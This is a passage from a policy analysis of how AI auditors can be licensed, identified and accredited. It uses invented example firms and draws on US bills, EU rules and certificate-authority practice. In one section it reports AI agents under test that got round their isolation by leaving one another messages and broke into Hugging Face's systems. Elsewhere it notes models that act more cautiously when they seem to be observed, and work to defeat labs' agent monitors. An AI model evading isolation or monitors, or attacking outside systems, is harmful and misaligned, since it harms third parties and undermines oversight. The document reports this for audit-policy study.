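Virginia's bill began as the most ambitious of the three. Under the original version, organisations that wanted to verify AI systems would have applied to the state's information technology agency for a licence, and a new safety board would have helped to license and audit them (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The legislature replaced this plan with a study. The governor approved the revised bill on 8 April, and it took effect on 1 July (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

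In its final form, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. Virginia currently has no licence for AI auditors and no public register of them.

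### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that is not yet law, would create a national licence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives with supporters from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was pending in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. This auditor would not need a licence, and the requirements for it are almost the same as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed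 IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices were good enough, and report at least every six months.

The bill has stricter licensing requirements than any of the state laws. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its subcontractors, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. A senior official in the Department of Commerce could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

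The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, its methods became obsolete, or it lost its independence. The official would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Holding IVOs responsible for their results as well as their procedures could encourage careful work, but it might also discourage them from taking on the riskiest developers, where an outside check is most useful.

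If the bill passed in this form, Penhallow could truthfully advertise that it had audited a frontier developer under federal law, even if it had never applied for a licence. Only readers who knew the difference between an "audit" and an "assessment" would realise that nobody had approved the firm.

### External evaluators in the European Union

The EU mostly lets AI developers choose their own evaluators. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to have independent outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The evaluators should know the relevant risk, have experience testing models and keep information secure, but the code does not create a list of approved evaluators. A developer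 may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar enough to another that has already proved safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody qualified.

Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to appoint experts to examine a general-purpose model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. Some may come from the Commission's scientific panel, whose members must publicly declare their interests. The Commission therefore judges whether these experts are fit for the task, but it appoints them for its own investigations, and the appointment doesn't give them a status they could use to sell audits to anyone else.

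### How the approvals compare with certificate classes

The schemes differ most in who, if anyone, examines the auditor.

| Scheme | Who judges the auditor | What an approval establishes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 register | Nobody, unless the agency adds checks | Contact details and self-declaration, with permission to sell compliance audits | Opens by 1 January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 designation | The state agency | Fitness for the role, under criteria it has yet to write | Rules due by 1 January 2028 |
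| Illinois, yearly audit | The developer | Nothing, because the state approves no one | Starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Study due on 1 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Nothing, because no licence is needed | Bill in committee when last listed |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO licence | The Department of Commerce | Fitness for the role | Bill in committee when last listed |
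| EU code of practice | The developer | Nothing official | Applies to developers that sign |
| EU AI Act, appointed experts | The European Commission | Fitness for a particular evaluation | In the AI Act |

Like VeriSign's original class 1 certificates, entries in California's register may contain unverified information, but they will look more official because they will appear on a government website. VeriSign at least made a limited check of the applicant's email address, while AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to find out whether anyone at Penhallow answers the address or telephone number in its entry.

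Registration still brings an auditor under legal duties and lets the state punish it, which a certificate cannot do. The agency is also the right authority for the claim "registered in California", because it grants that status itself. An entry would be good evidence that Penhallow is allowed to sell compliance audits, but poor evidence that it does them well or that the firm behind the entry is the Penhallow the engineer has heard of.

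People could easily mistake registration for an endorsement. An auditor must display its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the statement that registration is not an endorsement is required only on the agency's website. People who see the number on a brochure may never look for that statement, just as Levi and Koç expected few recipients to look for CAs' disclaimers.

The legislature had some reason not to promise more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and notes the difficulty of designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An agency that can't yet define a good audit would struggle to decide who can perform one. But it could check an applicant's legal identity now, using the same company registers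 that certificate authorities use.

None of the schemes is mainly meant to check legal identity. The selective ones will probably establish it anyway, since an official can hardly judge a firm's staff and finances without knowing which firm it is. The omission matters most for the register, because AB 1405 does not require business names to be unique. A second "Penhallow Assurance" could register and receive its own valid number, much as Carroll's Kentucky company received a valid certificate for "Stripe, Inc".

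### Confirming that a report came from a listed auditor

Suppose it is March 2029 and the hospital engineer receives an audit report by email, apparently from Penhallow. The covering note describes the firm as registered in California. She could check this in three steps:

1. Open the register on the agency's own website, without following a link in the email.
2. Search for Penhallow and read its entry.
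3. Contact the firm using the details in that entry, and ask it to confirm the report's date and fingerprint.

The second step may already cause trouble. CalMatters' text of AB 1405 requires the registration number on advertisements but not in reports, so the engineer may have only a name to search for, and that name could match more than one firm. The third step protects her against an outsider who has borrowed the real Penhallow's name, but it fails if the impostor made the entry, because he will answer the telephone himself, as Carroll did for "Cloudflare, Inc".

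Software could do better if the register contained something to check a digital signature against. Neither California nor Illinois requires the state to publish an auditor's public key, certificate or key fingerprint. The report under AB 1405 must include a statement signed and dated by the auditor, but the law doesn't require a cryptographic signature, so a scanned handwritten one would probably be enough. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature and is no more specific about its form.

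Penhallow could sign the report with a class 2 certificate anyway. The engineer would then know that Penhallow Assurance LLP, with a particular company number, had signed it. She would again have to match names to find the company in the register, because the register will not necessarily include company numbers. If the agency added a field for the company number or LEI, a program could do the whole check without her by comparing that field with the number in the certificate.

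Until then, an auditor such as Penhallow could add the fingerprint of its signing key to its own entry. The agency has to publish the description of up to 500 words that each auditor files, and nothing in AB 1405 seems to prevent the description from including a fingerprint, which would take only 64 characters in a common format. A report with a matching signature would then come from whoever controlled Penhallow's entry, or from someone who had stolen the key. This would not prove who Penhallow was, but if an outsider without the key put its registration number on a forged report, anyone who checked the signature could tell.

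Under EU product law, independent bodies check some high-risk AI systems before sale. The European Commission gives each body an identification number and publishes the numbers in a list. If a body took part in checking a product, its number must appear after the CE mark, the sign that the product meets EU rules. Buyers can use the number to look up who checked the product. This prevents confusion between firms with similar names, but it doesn't protect against forgery, because anyone can copy a printed number.

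In Illinois, the engineer's best first step would be to check the developer's website. If Calder Ridge is large enough for the law to apply, it must publish the redacted report there. Finding it would confirm that Calder Ridge accepted Penhallow as its auditor, which she could not learn from California's register. Her copy's fingerprint would match the published report's only if she had been sent the same redacted version. Otherwise, she would have to compare the text herself. She would also be relying on Calder Ridge to publish the report as Penhallow wrote it. The federal bill would give regulators a better safeguard, because an IVO would send each assessment to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time.

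It is also harder to check the auditor of an old report. Suppose California removes Penhallow from the register in June 2029 and the engineer looks it up in September. AB 1405 requires the agency to publish details of registered auditors, but not a record of former ones or the dates they joined and left. She would find no entry, and couldn't tell whether Penhallow had lost its registration in June or had never had one. She could have found out from a list like a CA's revocation list, which gives a date for each entry.

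## What shows that an AI auditor is competent and independent

Proof that Penhallow Assurance LLP signed a report doesn't show that the report is any good. The hospital engineer could have the firm's company number, a valid class 2 certificate and a current entry in California's register, and still not know whether Penhallow's staff understand AI models, whether Calder Ridge could influence their conclusions, or how much Calder Ridge let them see.

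People can know who an evaluator is and that it tested a model, yet still assume too much about what the tests amounted to. This happened to METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation and without any right or duty to tell outsiders what it found.

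### Competence, independence, scope and access

A competent auditor can do the work that a particular audit requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in an interview with Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and can't audit any role it lacks. Few firms could meet that standard alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with nearly 50 authors, would let a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biological weapons, as long as the lead auditor took responsibility for the whole report.

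An auditor is independent if the company it audits can't reward or punish it for its conclusions. A fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would find this limit hard to meet, since five equal clients would each provide 20% of its fees.

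The scope of an engagement is what the auditor agreed to examine. Penhallow might correctly find that Calder Ridge's public model is well protected, while the lab's own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. Relying on the audit would be a similar mistake if Calder Ridge relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool the week after.

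Access is how deeply the auditor could look within that scope. With shallow access, it sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. With deep access, it can inspect the weights, training records and internal decisions, and question staff. Chiodo thinks access to people matters more than access to files, since an auditor with a million documents makes no more progress than one with none. Deep access also makes the auditor a target for attackers. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

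Giving auditors more access can make them less independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objected that people who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

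An auditor may need to hide its identity from the model. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Penhallow might therefore prove its identity to Calder Ridge and then test the model as an ordinary customer.

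### Who accredits the auditors

Older industries have a hierarchy for checking auditors. A certification body audits a company against a published standard and issues a certificate if the company passes. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether the certification body is competent to do this. Accreditation bodies assess one another under an international recognition arrangement, which the International Accreditation Forum developed so that a certificate with British accreditation would also be accepted abroad.

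| Level | Whom it judges | Nearest part of the CA system |
|---|---|---|
| International recognition arrangement | Accreditation bodies, which their peers assess | Root programme |
| National accreditation body | Certification bodies | Root CA |
| Certification body | Companies | Intermediate CA |
| Audited company | Nobody | Holder of an ordinary certificate |

Penhallow is at the bottom of the chain behind its email certificate, as an ordinary holder. If it became an accredited certification body, it would be in the position of an intermediate CA, with Calder Ridge below it. A mistake about Penhallow's competence could then affect every company it certified.

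An intermediate CA's certificate shows that its holder may sign other certificates, which a program can check in milliseconds, whereas accreditation records human assessors' judgement that a body is competent for a stated scope. A body accredited to certify information security isn't automatically accredited for AI. The engineer's software could confirm that a national accreditation body signed such a judgement, but not that the assessors were right.

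Enforcement is much weaker too. Browsers block certificates from untrusted CAs, but no software stops an unaccredited firm from auditing a company and issuing a certificate that bears the number of an international standard. In most places this is legal. The engineer has to check the certificate for an accreditation mark and, if there is one, look the firm up with the accreditation body. The experiments on browser users suggest that few people would do this.

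Withdrawal also works differently. When a CA revokes an intermediate certificate, every certificate below it should fail at once in any program that checks for revocation, whereas the customers of a certification body that loses its accreditation usually get some months to move to another body. The delay spares honest companies the scramble that eMudhra's customers went through, but it leaves doubtful certificates in use for longer.

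### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

Two standards extend this hierarchy to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records with which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. A company can hire a certification body to audit its system against that standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certification bodies themselves. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, says it adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

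The general standard already covers independence. It forbids certification bodies from selling advice on management systems, so Penhallow could not design Calder Ridge's procedures and then certify them. It allows the client to pay the certification body but classes the fee as a potential threat to impartiality. The certification body must identify such threats and show how it manages them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits.

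The new standard adds requirements specific to AI. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that certifiers' staff need their own competence criteria because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as the areas where AI poses unusual problems for auditors. According to a note in ISO/IEC (2025), accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria, so UKAS and its equivalents abroad now have specific requirements to test AI certifiers against.

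But auditing a management system is very different from testing a frontier model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Penhallow would ask whether Calder Ridge has a procedure for assessing the risks of a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether the records show that staff followed it. Someone testing the model would try to make it write working attack code. Calder Ridge could pass the audit and fail this test if its staff had followed a procedure whose own tests were weak.

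The certificate may also cover less than a reader expects. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers, so Calder Ridge could get a genuine certificate for its customer-service chatbot alone. According to IEC (2025), ISO's partner in the standard, it applies to audits of organisations that provide, develop or only use AI. A certifier could therefore spend years doing accredited audits of banks and retailers without ever testing a frontier model.

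### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A level shows how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favourable. For example, Penhallow could reach a high level of assurance that Calder Ridge's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
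|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training records, safety documents and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
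| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any process, decision or relevant person | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose and very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

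Higher levels change the auditor's methods as well as its access. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities and trusts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and checks that the model it received is the one customers use. At AAL-3, it would also account for the company's computing power to rule out large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to give even a rival government confidence in the result.

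The requirements for auditors rise with each level. AAL-1 requires only one evaluator with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 requires accredited organisations with a range of clients, and waiting periods for people who move between a developer and its auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at that level. The report assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, which fits the description of AAL-1. These judgements warrant some caution because three of the authors work at METR, and others work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI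 systems and would benefit if more developers bought audits.

METR's later work has gone beyond single models. In 2026 its staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. Each engagement took three weeks, so on length alone it would belong at AAL-1. I know of no published audit that clearly meets all the requirements of AAL-2.

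The lower levels are weak against fabricated evidence, and financial auditing shows how serious that can be. Ernst & Young (EY) approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to approve the latest set, because documents confirming that Wirecard had €1.9 billion in two Philippine banks turned out to be false. Wirecard collapsed within days. EY said in its defense that the fraud was elaborate and involved many parties, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover collusion. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

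Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and Enron, the American energy company, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. This fits Wirecard poorly, since its auditor, EY, had many bigger clients. The case better shows the risk of trusting documents that reach an auditor through the company's associates. EY was a licensed, world-famous firm, and a digital signature on its reports would have been valid.

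### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

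#### Money

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free credits from them. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

The credits were worth about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost. But METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before mid-August, and $400,000 is less than 0.6% of that. METR could also use the credits only to run OpenAI's models. It seems unlikely that METR softened its findings because of the credits.

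METR's need for OpenAI's cooperation is a more serious concern. The team had over a thousand transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of words long, and could analyse them in time only because OpenAI raised the team's usage limit tenfold. OpenAI also switched off filters that had blocked some of the analysis. METR might have been able to buy the credits, but only OpenAI could have given these permissions.

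#### Scope and access

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also did not look at how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

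OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that a third-party assessment by METR and Redwood informed OpenAI's own analysis. That is accurate, but METR did not see the report before it came out and was not asked to confirm what it said. A reader who recognised METR's name could easily miss these limits and might suppose that METR had vouched for the whole report.

METR's team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR complained in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days on site in all, and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its data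 were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good test because it did not depend on OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete.

METR could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had shut it off. For much of its analysis, METR relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of this same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

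#### Publication

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and the two agreed on wording to mark what was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

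METR discloses in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these considerations affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Rules about fees or shareholdings would not have revealed this kind of pressure. METR also praised OpenAI for answering questions freely and sharing more data than it had first planned to.

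US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the company was taking steps to limit independent accountability, and called for mandatory audits under his bill. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can bring in groups such as METR and compel companies to testify and hand over documents.

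METR came close to meeting a payment condition that Brundage and colleagues impose only at AAL-3. Its interviews with nine OpenAI researchers resemble AAL-2. But its investigation took six days, less than an AAL-1 audit normally would, and covered only one incident. A single grade for "independence" or "quality" would have hidden these differences, which readers need to know to judge the investigation.

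### Who should check the auditors

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies committed to using outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent reviews of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

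Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if customers insisted on it. Her article discloses this. Her point about the gap is still good, and her main example does not depend on her financial interest. Readers should be suspicious of a favourable report on a developer's safety controls from a firm that helped design them, whether or not the firm is accredited. She also concedes that experience of auditing companies does not by itself qualify anyone to test models.

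The main counterargument is that nobody yet knows what the criteria should be. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. An accreditation body that fixed its criteria now could approve firms for doing well on the wrong tests. Brundage and colleagues add that standards often take years to revise, while models change within months. They also say that companies learn to satisfy whatever measure an auditor uses without becoming safer.

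Strict criteria could also keep out the people who are best at the work. Accreditation favours firms with written quality procedures, long records and staff to handle the paperwork. Small research groups have few of these, even if they developed the tests that everybody else uses. Because auditors are scarce, excluding these groups would be a serious loss. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on the state's audit law, Bramwell (2026) complains that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

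Without criteria, though, developers can shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose setting an audit's aims without prescribing its methods. Individuals could earn a basic credential and additional ones for specialities such as cybersecurity, and people without credentials could still do limited technical work under a qualified lead. Buyers could require the whole organisation to be accredited, but only in certain cases, such as government contracts. Academic researchers could train as part-time auditors. These measures would address much of the worry about exclusion, but somebody would still have to decide what the basic credential should test.

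As a model for overseeing AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A similar nonprofit body for AI would set standards, examine finished audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Governments would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion. This would test competence more directly than a list of qualifications does, but the developer would have to give access to two auditors.

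Accreditation would have made little difference to METR's investigation. Few people doubted its skill, and its main difficulties were narrow scope, limited time and OpenAI's control over the data and the text. No accreditation body has the kind of power over an AI developer that Google used against eMudhra. If Calder Ridge refused to show Penhallow its training records, Penhallow could say so in its report or resign, and Calder Ridge could look for another auditor.

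## What a tiered scheme for AI developers and auditors would need

The hospital engineer could learn from a well-designed certificate which model the report covers, who recognises Penhallow as an auditor, and that Calder Ridge kept its training records closed to Penhallow. No certificate could make Calder Ridge open those records. The parts for such a scheme mostly exist, but nobody has put them together for AI. The four tiers described here are only an illustration, and no government or standards body has proposed them.

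### Four tiers of claim

| Tier | Claim | Who can attest | Evidence | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The holder controls an address or account | A CA, a login provider or a model-sharing site | A correct answer to a challenge, or a login | 90 days | It expires, or the attester revokes it when control changes |
| 2 | The key belongs to a legal entity with a unique number | A CA or a similar issuer | The company register, and contact through details the applicant did not supply | One year | The attester revokes it if the company closes, changes its name or loses its key |
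| 3 | The entity has a stated role | Only the body that grants or records the role | That body's own decision | One week, renewed automatically | The body stops renewing it and publishes the date |
| 4 | The entity developed this model version, or carried out this audit | For a model, someone who has examined the training records; for an audit, the auditor, with the developer confirming the appointment | Training and computing records; the contract and the report | No expiry, because it describes a past event | The attester publishes a dated correction or withdrawal |

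The one-week limit in tier 3 means a firm that loses its approval can use its old certificate for at most seven days, even with software that never checks for revocation. The limit on who can attest is equally important, because a CA that wrote "approved auditor" into a certificate would only be repeating what California had told it, perhaps months earlier.

Tier 3 suits auditors better than developers, because no authority grants the status of "developer". A state agency can confirm something narrower, for example that Calder Ridge has filed as a large frontier developer in Illinois. The engineer wants to know whether Calder Ridge made this model, and that claim belongs in tier 4.

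A holder need not obtain the tiers in numerical order. A developer who uses a pseudonym could have a tier 4 statement about a model without a tier 2 certificate. Each claim should also have a separate certificate that ends under its own conditions. If California removes Penhallow from its register, the firm should lose its tier 3 certificate but still be able to sign its email.

### Two sample certificates

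Suppose it is March 2029 and Calder Ridge has released a model called Calder 4.1. Harrowgate Compute rented Calder Ridge the chips, and Tolland Records examined the training logs (both companies are also invented). The tier 4 certificates for the model and for Penhallow's audit might contain the following.

| Field | Developer certificate | Auditor certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Developed this model version | Audited this model version |
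| Holder | Calder Ridge AI Ltd, NTRGB-12345678 | Penhallow Assurance LLP, NTRGB-OC123456 |
| Fingerprint of holder's key | 5d0e…c412 | b7a9…03fe |
| Model hash | 9f3c…a71e | 9f3c…a71e |
| Related tier 3 claim | Listed in Illinois as a large frontier developer | Registered in California to sell compliance audits |
| Definition or standard used | "Developer" as in California's SB 53 | Calder Ridge's published safety framework |
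| Scope | The whole training run, 2 × 10^26 operations; no earlier model used | The decision to release version 4.1 |
| Not examined | Sources of the training data | Internal models, cybersecurity, training records |
| Evidence or access | Training logs and the chip supplier's records | Sampled documents, 12 interviews, the model through an online interface |
| Dates of the work | Training from June to November 2028 | Audit from 8 January to 23 February 2029 |
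| Conclusion | None | Calder Ridge missed two of its 14 commitments |
| Report hash | None | Full version e218…6b90; redacted version 41cc…d7f5 |
| Payment | Calder Ridge paid Tolland a fixed fee | Calder Ridge paid a fixed fee, 8% of Penhallow's income |
| Signed by | Harrowgate, for the computing; Tolland, for the link between the training run and these files | Penhallow; Calder Ridge, for the appointment only |
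| Where to check for withdrawal | Tolland's status page | Penhallow's status page |

The model hash covers all the model's files, including its templates. The engineer's program can compute the hash from her copy. If the two certificates contain the same hash, Penhallow audited the model that Calder Ridge released. A compressed copy has a different hash and would need its own statement.

The developer certificate needs two signatures because neither attester knows enough alone. Harrowgate's bills show that Calder Ridge used many chips for six months, but not which file the run produced. Tolland can connect the run to the file only if the logs are genuine, and it can check them against Harrowgate's figures, which Calder Ridge doesn't control.

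The field for what the auditor did not examine may be the most useful to a reader. Auditors would be tempted to leave it vague, so the standard should include a fixed list of subjects and require auditors to mark each one as examined or not examined.

### Parts that already exist

#### The verifiable LEI

An ordinary LEI is a code in a public database, and anyone can copy it. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that lets a company prove the code is its own. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), at the top of the chain, approves the issuers that sign these credentials for companies. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* explains that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, founded GLEIF in 2014 after the G20 governments called for a global LEI system.

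GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure. If Calder Ridge applied, it would go roughly like this:

1. The issuer checks that a representative has authority to sign for the company, and confirms that person's identity.
2. The representative appoints the people who will hold the company's keys, ideally three or more.
3. The keyholders prove who they are and join a live video meeting with the issuer's staff, without filters or avatars. Each signs a message that the issuer has created for that meeting.
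4. One member of the issuer's staff creates and signs the credential, and a second approves and signs it.
5. The keyholders sign to accept it. If there are two or more, at least two must sign.

This is stricter than a class 2 email check. No employee of the issuer can create a credential alone, and a thief who has one keyholder's key usually can't use it to accept a credential. The issuer must also report every credential to GLEIF, which shows it on the company's public LEI page and watches issuers' records for unreported credentials. Calder Ridge could check its LEI page for a credential it had not requested.

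Revocation is less straightforward. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) states that a credential must fail if any credential above it in the chain has been revoked. But when GLEIF terminates an issuer, it gives companies a 90-day grace period to move to another. That makes sense if the issuer failed its yearly review, but 90 days would be far too long if someone had stolen the issuer's keys.

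The vLEI system is still small. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* listed nine issuers in November 2026, eight of which had qualified since February 2025. A company needs an ordinary LEI before it can get a vLEI, and most don't have one. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, compares the roughly three million LEIs with the 625 million companies in one commercial database, a ratio of less than 0.5%. He explains that companies mostly get an LEI because a regulation forces them to. Many then let it lapse, and GLEIF reports a renewal rate of 57.1% for the second quarter of 2026.

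A vLEI covers tier 2 but not tier 3. GLEIF has role credentials, but its *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) concerns a person's official position within a company. According to GLEIF's *Organizational Identity Digital Identification and Verification using LEIs*, a company can issue some role credentials itself, so Penhallow could again call anyone on its staff a lead AI auditor. But the design also lets another body attach its own credential to a company's vLEI, so a state agency could add "registered auditor".

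Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that TrustAsia, which qualified in October 2026, will explore adding vLEIs to signed PDFs, including audit documents, which are similar to Penhallow's reports. GLEIF also wants companies to use vLEIs to show who sent an AI agent that makes payments, what the agent may do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*).

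#### EU qualified seals

An electronic seal is a company's counterpart to a person's signature. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a qualified certificate for seals must contain the company's name and its official registration number, if it has one. Only providers that a national supervisor has approved may issue these certificates, and each provider must pass an outside assessment at least every two years. Each member state publishes a signed, machine-readable list of its approved providers.

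The main advantage over an email certificate is legal. If Calder Ridge seals a safety report with a key kept in an approved device, courts throughout the EU must presume that the report is intact and came from Calder Ridge. A company that wanted to disown its report would have to produce evidence. This would help regulators more than the hospital.

The EU has also put roles into such certificates. Since September 2019, payment companies have had to identify themselves to banks with a qualified certificate that states their payment role and names the authority that registered them. This is a tier 3 claim inside a tier 2 certificate. It works, but the authority can withdraw a company's permission while the certificate is still valid, so a careful bank also checks the authority's register. A 2024 amendment to eIDAS offers a cleaner method, a separate signed attestation of a fact such as a public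 licence. An attestation from an approved provider has the same legal effect as the paper version.

Official approval has not always meant good security. DigiNotar was an approved issuer of qualified certificates under the older European rules when an intruder broke into its network.

#### Attribute certificates

The attribute certificate, which contains a role but no public key, has the right structure for tier 3. The role field that Farrell and colleagues specify has space for both the role's name and the authority behind it, so software could distinguish California's "registered auditor" from another authority's. They also describe an optional extension that limits which attributes an issuer may certify, which could prevent a body that approves auditors from certifying who developed a model.

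The rules for attribute certificates forbid their issuer to also be a CA, to avoid confusion over serial numbers and revocations. This separation would also be useful here, because someone who stole a CA's key could forge Penhallow's identity but not its approval.

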